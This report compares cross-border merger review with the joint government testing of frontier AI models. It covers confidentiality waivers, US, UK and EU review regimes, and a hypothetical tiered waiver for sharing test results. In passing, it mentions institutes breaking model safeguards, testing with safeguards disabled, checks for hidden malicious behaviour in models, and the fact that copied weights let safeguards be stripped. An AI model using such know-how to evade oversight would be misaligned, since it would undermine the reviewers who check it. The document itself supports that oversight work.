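# Lessons from cross-border merger review for the joint oversight of frontier AI models

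## How mergers and frontier models are reviewed today

Merger review is the examination of a planned merger by a competition authority, the public body that enforces competition law in a country or bloc of countries. In the United States, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share the work. The European Commission reviews the larger deals in the European Union, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers in the United Kingdom. Large companies that merge usually have customers in many countries, so many authorities examine the deal at the same time, each under its own law. Over three decades, these authorities have developed ways to share evidence, align their timetables and avoid contradictory rulings.

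Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell them in many countries at once. Since 2023, governments have begun to test these models before release, which is known as pre-deployment review, and some can now restrict a model's sale. Governments coordinate this work far less than competition authorities coordinate merger review. Nobody seems to have published a detailed account of how much of merger review practice could serve governments that want to review a frontier model together.

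### From notification to decision

In August 2022 Amazon agreed to buy iRobot, the maker of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, for about $1.7 billion. Both companies were American, but many Europeans shopped for vacuum cleaners on Amazon's websites, so the Commission and the CMA reviewed the deal, as did the FTC.

The companies' lawyers first work out which authorities they must notify of a deal by filing a formal description of it. Most merger laws, including those of the EU and the US, require notification of deals above certain thresholds, usually based on the companies' turnover or the value of the deal. In the UK notification is voluntary, but the CMA can review an unnotified deal, even after completion. Before filing, companies usually hold informal talks with the authority's staff about which markets the deal affects and what information the staff will need. These talks can last longer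 than the first stage of the review. Amazon notified the Commission in June 2023, ten months after announcing the purchase.

From then on the companies are under a standstill obligation, a legal duty not to complete the merger until the review is over. The duty exists because an authority that later objects has a hard time separating two companies that have already combined their staff, closed duplicate factories and read each other's price lists. In the EU, a company that completes too early risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. American law imposes the same duty, called a waiting period. British law has no automatic standstill, but the CMA can order the companies to keep their businesses separate while it investigates.

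The first phase is short (25 working days at the Commission, unless extended). Officials read the filing, send questions to customers and rivals, and decide whether the deal could plausibly harm competition. The great majority of mergers are approved in this phase. In the UK, the CMA cleared Amazon's deal at this stage, without conditions, in June 2023. The main reason was that few British households owned a robot vacuum cleaner and the small market was fairly competitive, according to García Pabón and Hogg (2024) in *Challenges and sources of divergence in cross-border merger review*, a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

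If doubts remain, the authority opens a second, in-depth phase, as the Commission did with Amazon in July 2023. It can demand large numbers of internal documents and sales data, and its economists model how the merged company would behave. The authority uses this work to develop a theory of harm, an account of how the merger would damage competition. The Commission's theory was that Amazon, the main place where people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain compared and bought robot vacuums, could make rival brands harder to find or sell there after the merger. As García Pabón and Hogg summarise the reasoning, Amazon would have had a motive to do this because it stood to gain more from extra iRobot sales than it would lose on rival products. The Commission sets out such objections in writing, and the companies may inspect the evidence and reply.

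An in-depth review can end in unconditional approval, approval with conditions (called remedies) or, as a last resort, prohibition. A structural remedy is the sale of a business or other assets, while a behavioural remedy is a promise about future conduct, such as to keep supplying a competitor. When the French water and waste companies Veolia and Suez merged, the Commission, the CMA and the Australian authority each approved the deal on condition that the companies sold certain assets. Mexico's authority prohibited Walmart's purchase of Cornershop, a grocery delivery platform, because it feared that Walmart would use the platform against the other shops that sold through it.

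Amazon and iRobot called off their deal in January 2024 without a formal prohibition. Amazon said the deal had "no path to regulatory approval in the European Union". Companies often withdraw when they expect to lose, so a count of formal prohibitions understates how many deals the authorities stop.

The Commission and the CMA can prohibit a merger without a judge's approval. Companies that disagree have to appeal, to the EU's General Court in Luxembourg or to the Competition Appeal Tribunal in London. In the United States, the DOJ or the FTC must sue and persuade a federal judge to issue an injunction to block a merger. The FTC can also hold a trial before its own administrative judge, but it normally still needs a federal court to keep the companies apart in the meantime. Once the US waiting period has run out, the companies can complete the merger unless a court stops them or they have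 promised the agency to wait.

### Many authorities and no world authority

The OECD uses "cross-border merger" to mean one that involves companies from more than one jurisdiction or affects markets in more than one. García Pabón and Hogg report that by 2020 such deals made up 47% of all mergers worldwide by value and 36% by number. The number of jurisdictions with a competition law grew roughly sevenfold between 1990 and 2020. By 2024 every OECD member except Luxembourg had a merger control system.

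Each of these authorities enforces only its own law, for the benefit of its own market. No international body can approve a merger for all of them or overrule any of them. Two organisations recommend common practices, but neither can require an authority to follow them.

The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, with a permanent staff in Paris. Its Competition Committee brings officials together to discuss policy and cases. The main text on mergers is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Merger Review* (2025), which member governments first adopted in 2005 and revised in June 2025. The 2005 version dealt mostly with procedure, and the revision added principles on how to analyse a merger and how to design remedies. Countries that adhere to it agree, among other things, to:

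- have clear criteria for which mergers companies must notify, and claim jurisdiction only over mergers with a real connection to their territory
- impose a standstill obligation where notification is compulsory
- consider a faster procedure for mergers that are unlikely to raise concerns
- review a merger in the same way wherever the companies have their seat
- accept a remedy only if it resolves the competition concern entirely, with structural remedies preferred
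- cooperate with other reviewing authorities on remedies, so that these do not clash

If no remedy would be enough, the authority should "adopt or seek" a prohibition. The wording covers both the Commission, which can adopt one, and the DOJ, which has to seek one in court.

The members of the International Competition Network (ICN) are competition authorities rather than governments. Officials from 14 jurisdictions founded it in 2001, and it now includes well over a hundred agencies, many from countries outside the OECD. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Staff from member agencies draft recommended practices in working groups, including one on mergers, and each agency can adopt these practices at home. The ICN and the OECD overlap a good deal, and the OECD text expressly recognises the ICN's work on merger review.

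### The United States: a voluntary framework that nobody outside can read

The United States, the home of most frontier developers, has two arrangements for testing models before release.

The older one runs through a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The centre began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name matches an executive order of 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

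NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's mandate. CAISSI is to be industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden malicious behaviour. CAISSI is also to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a task relevant to any dealings with foreign reviewers.

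Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024 that gave the centre access to their major new models before and after release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pre-deployment evaluations, and the government announced that it had renegotiated the two older agreements (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Developers that haven't signed an agreement have no obligations to the centre, and the centre has no power to delay a release.

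The centre's standing within the government has been unsettled since then. In June officials told it to pause public reports of its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo summarised, although the web page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released that month. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. An Associated Press story of 8 November reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026), and that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, 2026).

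The newer arrangement comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer with a model in progress could ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, would decide after consulting other officials, using a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyber operations. If the model is covered, the developer could give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government would also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, to help protect critical infrastructure.

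Under the order, the 30 days run back from the date on which the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". People often describe them as a period before public release, but the public may get the model later.

Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, so developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists such refusals as a possible gap, along with criteria that cover too few models and a review too short to find the risks.

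Officials finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, but they have not published it. The benchmark and the threshold for coverage are classified, but The Next Web reported that the framework itself is not and that the White House has chosen to withhold it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The executive order is therefore the only official text that outsiders, including foreign governments without special access, can read.

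Other details come from people who attended or heard about White House meetings with the industry on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account. The framework applies to closed models, whose developers don't release the underlying files, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few of the developer's employees may use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so no single agency is in charge. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to hand over models close to their final form. It was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

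The arrangement exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Mitchell's (2026) report for the Daily Signal, officials told the companies that they were considering extending it to these models. The companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, as Fortune (2026) reported, but smaller developers that were not invited have had to guess at its terms.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the order, the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for who may become a trusted partner. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, as independent assessors and leaving the final decision with the agencies.

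Critics dispute whether the system is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". The criticism has some merit, since the government has other means of restricting models. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its most advanced models. But export controls come from a different body of law, and the order itself gives no official the right to delay or forbid a release. While the framework remains secret, it is hard to judge whether a developer would face consequences for refusing a review.

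### The United Kingdom: testing by agreement

The British reviewer is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its researchers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. They also try to break the safeguards that developers use to prevent misuse.

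AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. No British statute requires a company to give AISI a model before release, to provide a particular version, or to wait for the results. When AISI finds a problem, it can tell the developer, which then decides whether to fix it, delay the release or go ahead. AISI is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. Notifying the CMA of a merger is also voluntary, but the CMA can investigate a merger that was not notified and can ultimately order the companies to undo it.

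### The European Union: compulsory duties without prior approval

The EU's AI Act, which applies directly in all member states, has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. The Commission's AI Office handles enforcement and is separate from the department that reviews mergers.

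The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that covers frontier models. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may learn of a model while it is still in training. The provider must also test the model, including by deliberate attack, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to sending the AI Office a report on each such model around the time it goes on the market.

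None of this is an approval procedure. The provider tests its own model and decides when to release it. Notification does not trigger a standstill, and the Act does not require the Commission to examine every model notified to it.

When it sees cause, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code, for that purpose. It may then request that the provider reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request or refuses access for an evaluation, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is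 higher. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

The table compares who reviews mergers with who reviews models. "Wait" means to hold off on completing a merger or releasing a model.

| Reviewer | Is review compulsory? | Must the company wait? | Who may stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
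| DOJ and FTC (mergers) | Yes, above a size threshold | Yes, until the waiting period ends | A court, at the agency's request |
| European Commission (mergers) | Yes, above turnover thresholds | Yes, until approval | The Commission, subject to appeal |
| CMA (mergers) | Notification is voluntary, but the CMA can open a review itself | Only if the CMA orders it or a specific restriction applies | The CMA, subject to appeal |
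| US framework under Executive Order 14409 (models) | No | No, but developers that take part offer up to 30 days' access before release to trusted partners | Nobody under the order; the government has used export controls |
| CAISSI (models) | No | No | Nobody at CAISSI |
| AISI (models) | No | No | Nobody at AISI |
| European Commission (models) | The provider's duties are compulsory; the Commission chooses which models to evaluate | No | The Commission, which can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU |

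## Sharing confidential information between authorities

Two authorities reviewing the same merger want many of the same documents, but they cannot freely share their files. Companies submit price lists, board papers and product plans on the understanding that officials will keep them secret, and in most countries the law requires this. Authorities can still cooperate because much of what they need to discuss is not confidential, and companies often let them share the rest by signing a confidentiality waiver, a letter that allows one authority to pass the company's protected information to another.

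### Three classes of information

The International Competition Network's *Merger Cooperation and Information Exchange*, a guide for officials, sorts information into three classes.

Public information is anything an outsider could find, such as published decisions, investor reports and trade press articles. Officials may share it freely, which is useful because some public court papers are hard to get from abroad (OECD/ICN, 2021). The guide advises officials to send a link instead of the document to avoid later disputes about whether it was public.

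Agency non-public information is an authority's own unpublished views and plans, which no statute forbids officials to disclose but which they normally keep to themselves. It includes whether an investigation is open, when a decision is likely, how the staff define the market, what theory of harm they are pursuing and which remedies might work. Officials can often share all this without asking the companies, provided the other authority has agreed to keep it confidential. They may describe what customers think of a deal without identifying the customers, and discuss which remedy would solve a problem without revealing that the companies have offered it.

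Company-confidential information is information that the merging companies and others have supplied and that the authority's rules protect, including internal documents, emails, sales data, testimony and remedy proposals. An authority needs a waiver or a special legal power to pass it on.

The limits on what authorities may share vary by country. In some countries, even the fact that a company has notified a merger is confidential, and officials may discuss timing only in general terms. Under American and British freedom of information law, an authority that shows its analysis to outsiders may lose the right to withhold it from the public. However, many jurisdictions take the view that two authorities investigating the same deal have a common interest, so an authority keeps that right when it shares its analysis with the other.

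### What the law forbids

The American rules come mainly from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies to notify the authorities of mergers. The Act exempts these filings from public disclosure. It allows exceptions for legal proceedings and for Congress, but not for foreign authorities. The United States' *International Cooperation on Merger cases as a tool for effective enforcement* (2015), a paper for a United Nations conference, explains that the protection also covers everything the DOJ and the FTC obtain by compulsion. At the FTC, this includes material that a company volunteers in place of a formal demand.

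In the EU, Article 17 of the Merger Regulation allows the Commission to use information it collects only for the investigation, and forbids officials to disclose anything covered by professional secrecy. The EU's founding treaties bind staff to that duty of secrecy even after they leave. The Commission sends copies of merger notifications to EU national authorities, but it needs the company's consent to share them with American or British authorities.

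Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 forbids British public authorities to disclose information about a business except through listed "gateways", one of which is consent, and unauthorised disclosure is a crime. Section 243 is a gateway for disclosure to overseas authorities, and OECD/ICN list it among the few national provisions of this kind. As first enacted, however, the section excluded information from merger investigations, so British officials had to rely on waivers to share it.

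### What a company signs

An authority can ask a company for a waiver, or the company can offer one. A company representative then signs a letter to the authority that holds the information. Each authority needs its own letter because each holds the material under its own law. A company with a deal under review in Washington and Brussels normally writes to both authorities at the same time so that they can share information with each other. Customers and competitors that have given evidence can sign waivers too.

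Under the FTC and Department of Justice's *Model Waiver of Confidentiality*, a company allows the agency to share its information only with the foreign authorities it names, and only for a single investigation. The waiver covers information such as documents, data, testimony and remedy proposals, including where these appear in the agency's internal analyses. The International Competition Network's *Appendix C. ICN Model Waiver Form* has a similar clause about analyses. Without such a clause, an economist who had built a model from a company's sales figures could not show the results to a colleague abroad.

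A company may prefer to grant a narrower waiver. The ICN form notes that the parties can do this, for example by only letting the authorities discuss possible remedies. The American agencies discourage narrower waivers. In guidance on their form, the FTC and Department of Justice (2015) say that they intend the form for almost all civil cases and that managers must review any narrower version.

The American waiver does not cover privileged information, chiefly confidential advice from a lawyer to a client. US agencies generally cannot demand this information, and they promise not to seek it from a foreign authority either. The company is supposed to mark privileged documents clearly. If an agency receives one anyway, it treats the disclosure as accidental, returns, sets aside or destroys the document, and does not use it until the privilege claim is resolved. The clause matters because countries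 define privilege differently. EU competition law, for instance, does not protect advice from in-house lawyers, while American law generally does. The Commission may therefore lawfully hold a memo that the DOJ could not have obtained directly.

The receiving agency agrees to treat the information as if it had requested it directly from the company. For a US agency, this means claiming every available exemption if someone files a freedom of information request, and telling the company if the requester sues. When the case closes, the agency returns or destroys the documents, with some exceptions. But the clause that protects the information also allows the agency to use it as its own, so a document the company gave to the European Commission may help the DOJ build a case against the merger.

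The foreign authority's law protects information sent to that authority, and the company has to judge for itself whether that protection is good enough. The waiver describes the authority's policy but is not a contract with the authority, which doesn't sign it.

The agencies say that refusing a waiver will not prejudice the outcome of an investigation, but may affect its timing and make inconsistent results more likely. They recommend signing one early, while staff are still working out their theories of harm. Most of the exchange then takes place by telephone, and authorities give each other access to the documents only in some cases.

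### The Ecolab case

*Practical Aspects of International Cooperation in Merger Cases* (International Competition Network, 2013) includes slides by two officials of the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), which handled first-phase merger reviews in the UK until the CMA took over in 2014. They described a case in which Ecolab, an American water treatment and chemicals company, was buying Permian Mud Service, a Texas company that mainly sold chemicals to oil and gas producers. The DOJ was conducting an in-depth review while the OFT was in its first phase. The supply chains were global, and third parties had raised strong concerns.

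The authorities began to cooperate before they had a confidentiality waiver. They compared theories of harm, their questions for third parties, and the progress and timing of their investigations. The companies signed a waiver fairly early, and the authorities could then share the companies' internal documents, their own working papers and the details of the American remedy.

The OFT gained a good deal from this because the DOJ had access to many more documents, as expected in an in-depth review. The OFT also confirmed that a remedy would deal with part of the transaction, and because it knew the American timetable, no announcement surprised it. The officials valued being able to test their reasoning with colleagues, though they stressed that consistency did not mean reaching the same decision.

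The waiver had limits. The OFT could not base its decision on evidence that it had not seen, so it needed the documents themselves rather than summaries from the US authorities. The companies could waive confidentiality only for their own information, so the authorities had to anonymise what customers and competitors had said before discussing it with each other.

### Why companies sign or refuse

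Companies sign waivers mostly because they want a quick and consistent result. Joseph Krauss, a lawyer who advises merging companies, told the same seminar that authorities in contact with each other can drop weak issues sooner, reach more consistent decisions and ask for compatible remedies. A faster review saves companies money when a standstill obligation prevents them from completing the merger until it is cleared. In American merger investigations, companies waive confidentiality "routinely", according to the United States paper. They can also decide on waivers one jurisdiction at a time, as they did when the disk drive maker Western Digital bought a competitor from Hitachi and the FTC cooperated with ten foreign authorities.

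Companies also have practical reasons to refuse a waiver. Krauss mentioned the risk that secrets would reach competitors or the public, the loss of privilege, and uncertainty about how the recipient would use the information. He added that a waiver may be pointless if the two authorities are looking at different markets. José Alexandre Buaiz Neto, a Brazilian lawyer, listed delays, "excessive" analysis and the "alignment of arguments" among companies' worries. The last presumably means that a company has to make consistent arguments to every authority. If it has told one authority that a market is worldwide and another that it is national, it has a motive to stop them from sharing information.

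In 2019, the OECD and ICN surveyed competition authorities about how often they used waivers in merger cases. Of the 46 authorities that answered the question, 33% never shared business information under a waiver, another 33% did so in fewer than a fifth of their cases, and only 20% did so in most of them. More authorities shared agency non-public information. Only 17% never shared theories of harm, and 19% never shared the status of an investigation.

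Some authorities have no power to use waivers, some rarely see a cross-border merger, and others do not ask for waivers, so the 33% is not a measure of corporate refusal. Of the 43 authorities in the survey that could use waivers, 12 did not actively seek them. Authorities ranked legal limits as the most important and most frequent obstacle to cooperation in general. Of those who answered, 61% rated legal limits highly important, compared with 45% for missing waivers. Among authorities with experience of waivers, the share reporting difficulty in obtaining them fell from 36% in 2012 to about 22% in 2019.

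The trend may since have turned. Hirst (2026) reported in *Withholding waivers in merger review is self-defeating, says EU’s Loriot* that Guillaume Loriot, the Commission's deputy director-general for mergers, told a conference in March 2026 that companies were increasingly withholding waivers. He called this "shooting yourself in the foot", because a deal that affects several jurisdictions needs a remedy that makes sense in all of them. Loriot gave no figures in the article, and he has an interest in persuading companies to sign. But he sees most of the large international deals, so his impression deserves some weight.

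The FTC had tried to make waivers more routine. Its new merger notification form, in force from February 2025, required buyers to list the foreign authorities they were notifying. It also had optional boxes that companies could tick to let the American agencies share information with foreign authorities and US states. On 12 February 2026 a federal court in Texas set aside the new requirements (Byrne, Cary and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. District Court Vacates FTC’s 2024 HSR Filing Rule*). The FTC had estimated that the form would raise the average preparation time from 37 hours to 105, and the judge held that the agency had failed to show benefits that justified this burden. The judge suspended the ruling for seven days so that the FTC could seek an injunction pending appeal. The ruling was about the burden of the form as a whole, and companies can still sign a separate waiver letter.

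### Sharing without consent

A few authorities can share company-confidential information without asking the company. Some rely on a provision in national law, known as a gateway, and others on a second-generation agreement, in which two countries commit to cooperate more deeply than by consultation alone. Only seven authorities told OECD/ICN in 2019 that they could share information this way outside regional networks such as the EU's, one more than in 2012. Of the authorities that answered, 95% said they never did so in merger cases.

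Legal powers to share evidence without consent can have little practical effect. In the United States, a 1994 law allows the DOJ and the FTC to make agreements with foreign authorities for this purpose. By the time of the OECD/ICN report, they had made only one, with Australia in 1999. Even that agreement does not allow them to share merger notifications, because the 1994 law excludes information that companies file under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act.

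Governments find it much easier to sign weaker agreements. By April 2017, competition authorities in OECD countries and their partners had signed at least 180 memoranda of understanding, most of which leave confidentiality law unchanged. A stronger agreement usually requires new legislation, and the secrecy rules are often in general laws on public servants or trade secrets, which a competition authority cannot easily get changed. The two sides also have to trust each other's courts, since a judge in the receiving country might order the information disclosed. A 2014 OECD recommendation encourages members to consider legal gateways for sharing confidential information and suggests safeguards, including that the recipient should use the information only for the agreed purpose and oppose third-party requests to see it.

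Waivers have probably also reduced demand for these agreements. A company that wants a merger approved has much more reason to cooperate than a suspected cartel member. Authorities told OECD/ICN that some targets of conduct investigations would not sign waivers.

### Joint tests of frontier models

Governments have already shared some work on frontier models. In April 2024 the American and British institutes, now CAISI and AISI, signed a memorandum of understanding on testing. Later that year they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They examined both models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, as well as the strength of Claude's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published their findings together. The American institute found, for example, that o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity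 challenges, compared with 35% for the best reference model.

These models are long obsolete, but the arrangement is still of interest. Each developer gave both institutes access, so neither institute had to obtain the model from the other. When NIST announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, it said that the American institute would give them feedback in close collaboration with the British one. The developers therefore knew before the tests began that the institutes would work together, and had in effect consented to it.

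Since then the institutes have mostly shared methods. Both belong to a network of ten institutes and governments that completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) reports that Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to share information on the risks of frontier models and to explore coordinated evaluations. Access to the models themselves has become less certain. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. The White House had reversed this request by October, according to The Straits Times'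 *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

EU law goes further for AI than it did for mergers. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU, where this is necessary and the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The article doesn't require the company's consent for the exchange. It also requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, must store it securely, and must delete it once it has served its purpose.

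On paper, then, the AI Office has a legal gateway for sharing confidential information of a kind that few competition authorities have. It is less clear whether the Office could use it to share information with AISI or CAISSI, since neither is a regulator in the usual sense and the Commission would first have to conclude an arrangement with their governments.

CAISI and AISI obtain models by agreement, so the agreement can specify who else may see the results. General law still applies to their staff. In the US, for example, a federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. A waiver in the testing agreement would give the company's permission to share, much as a waiver letter does in a merger review.

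### What a waiver could cover for a frontier model

Once a merger is announced, officials can discuss its timing and their analysis without revealing much confidential information. With an unreleased model, even its existence may be secret. If AISI told a foreign institute that it had begun testing a new model, a leak could reveal the developer's plans to its competitors. For similar reasons, some merger laws protect the fact that a merger has been notified. Reviewers of models would therefore need the developer's consent for some conversations that competition officials can usually have without asking the companies involved.

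The material in a model review also varies widely in sensitivity. Test results are the closest match to the analyses that merger waivers cover. A score on a set of cyber challenges is fairly harmless, but the details behind it may not be. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities before release. A full description of how to defeat a safeguard is useful to an attacker until the developer fixes the weakness. If the results compare the model with another company's unreleased model, that company must also consent, for the same reason that Ecolab could not waive confidentiality on its customers' behalf.

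Safety documentation, such as the developer's risk assessment or a description of its safeguards, resembles the internal documents in a merger file. An ordinary confidentiality waiver, with its exception for legal advice, would therefore suit it well.

Merger review has no real counterpart to model access. The reviewer needs to query the model for days or weeks, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. The developer can give each reviewer a separate account, log what the reviewer does, and close the account afterwards. With separate accounts, as in 2024, the authorities don't have to pass anything to each other.

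A model's weights, the numerical values it learns in training, are far more dangerous to share. Anyone who copies them can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards. The usual promise to return or destroy documents offers little protection, since a single hidden copy would defeat it. Most tests do not require a reviewer to hold the weights, so a sensible waiver would leave them with the developer.

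The most sensitive information may be a government's own findings about a model. A classified finding might show how the model performs against a real military network, or reveal what an intelligence agency already knows about a weakness. The developer that supplied the model may never see these findings.

The table shows how a tiered waiver might work if CAISI and AISI were both testing an American developer's new model. It does not describe any existing agreement.

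| Tier | What the developer would permit | Main condition | Is the developer's consent enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test results | CAISSI and AISI exchange scores and analyses | Working attack methods go only to named staff | Yes, unless a government has classified the results or another company's secrets are in them |
| Safety documentation | Both institutes read and discuss the same documents | Use for this model only; legal advice stays out | Usually |
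| Access to the model | The developer opens a separate account for each institute | Fixed period, secure premises, full logs | Not if export controls require a government licence |
| Weights | No transfer; staff run special tests on the developer's own computers | Nobody takes a copy away | Not if export controls require a government licence |
| Classified findings | Nothing, because the secret is not the developer's | The government that owns the secret sets the terms | No |

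A developer would look closely at which other authorities could join, because the AI Office, unlike AISI, can impose fines. If the developer let AISI send its results to the AI Office on the terms of the American merger waiver, the AI Office could use them as if it had requested them itself, possibly in an enforcement case. The developer might therefore insist that recipients use the results only to assess safety. That restriction would offer limited protection, since the Commission can demand documents from the developer directly.

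Developers also have less to gain than merging companies from signing a waiver. A merging company signs partly to shorten a review that is holding up its deal, but AISI's tests do not hold up a release. A waiver could still spare a developer from answering the same questions twice or receiving contradictory requests. The merger record offers no direct evidence on whether this would be enough for developers to sign.

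Governments exchange classified findings under their own security agreements, regardless of the developer's wishes. A government that receives such findings normally needs permission from the government that supplied them to pass them on. Britain and the United States have shared intelligence in this way for decades, so American officials could give AISI a classified finding if they chose to. A 2007 agreement between the EU and the United States protects the classified information they exchange, but does not oblige either side to share any.

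## Aligning review timetables

Two authorities gain most from a confidentiality waiver when they are reviewing a merger at the same time. If one has already cleared the deal, it can share what it learned, but it can no longer rethink its theory of harm or ask for a remedy that suits both authorities. Each authority works to the deadlines in its own law, so companies cannot align the reviews simply by filing everywhere on the same day.

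### Why reviews drift apart

Suppose two companies file with the American agencies, the European Commission and the CMA on the same day, and all three authorities find serious problems.

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act usually makes the companies wait 30 days before closing the deal. During that time, the agency can issue a second request, a long demand for documents and data. The companies then have to wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied. They largely control how fast they comply, and most need several months.

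The Commission and the CMA have fixed periods for both phases. The table shows when each review would end if nobody extended it.

| Authority | First phase | In-depth phase | End of full review | Main ways to extend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DOJ or FTC | 30 days | Until 30 days after both companies comply with the second request | No fixed date | Timing agreement with the companies |
| European Commission | 25 working days | 90 working days | After about 23 weeks | 10 working days if the companies offer remedies in the first phase; 15 if they offer them late in the second; up to 20 more at their request or with their consent |
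| CMA | 40 working days | 24 weeks | After about 32 weeks | Up to 8 weeks for special reasons; further time by agreement with the companies |

The American and European reviews are well aligned at first. The American 30-day period ends in the fifth week, within a few days of the Commission's decision on whether to open an in-depth review. The CMA takes three weeks longer than the Commission to reach that point and finishes its full review nine weeks later. Public holidays and the short interval between the two British phases add a little more to the gap. If the companies use every European extension in the table, the Commission's review takes 160 working days, or 32 weeks, and ends at about the same time as a British review without extensions.

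Companies rarely file everywhere on the same day. García Pabón and Hogg point out that some laws require companies to notify within a set time after signing the agreement, while others leave the date to them. Each authority also requires different documents, sometimes translated and legally certified, and the companies' lawyers can prepare only a limited number of filings at once. In the iRobot case, Amazon did not notify the Commission until the month the CMA cleared the deal.

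The two largest systems, the EU and the US, also do their work at different stages. In the EU, much of it happens in talks before filing, and companies usually settle any concerns in the first phase. American agencies do more of their work after the filing. They issue second requests more often than the Commission opens in-depth reviews, and the length of the process is hard to predict. If companies file in both places on the same day, the Commission may therefore already know the case well when the American agency is just starting.

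### Tools for closing the gap

The Commission, the DOJ and the FTC addressed these problems in a joint statement of best practices, which they issued in 2002 and revised in 2011 after businesses complained that they needed clearer advice. The revised statement is not binding and covers only deals that raise concerns on both sides of the Atlantic. The legal news site Mondaq published a detailed summary of it.

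The first tool is early contact. The best practices recommend that companies approach both authorities as soon as they can and say where else they will file, when, and whether anything makes the timing urgent. The authorities also talk to each other during this period, even before the Commission has accepted the formal filing. Some authorities ask about foreign reviews on their notification forms, so that they do not have to rely on the companies to raise the subject.

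The authorities then draw up a tentative timetable for consulting each other. The best practices suggest that they talk:

- before the American agency issues a second request or closes its investigation
- no later than three weeks into the Commission's first phase, when the answers from customers and rivals are in
- before the Commission clears the deal in the first phase or opens an in-depth review
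- before the Commission sends the companies its formal objections, or ends an in-depth review without sending any
- before the American staff recommend a course of action to their leadership
- when talks about remedies begin
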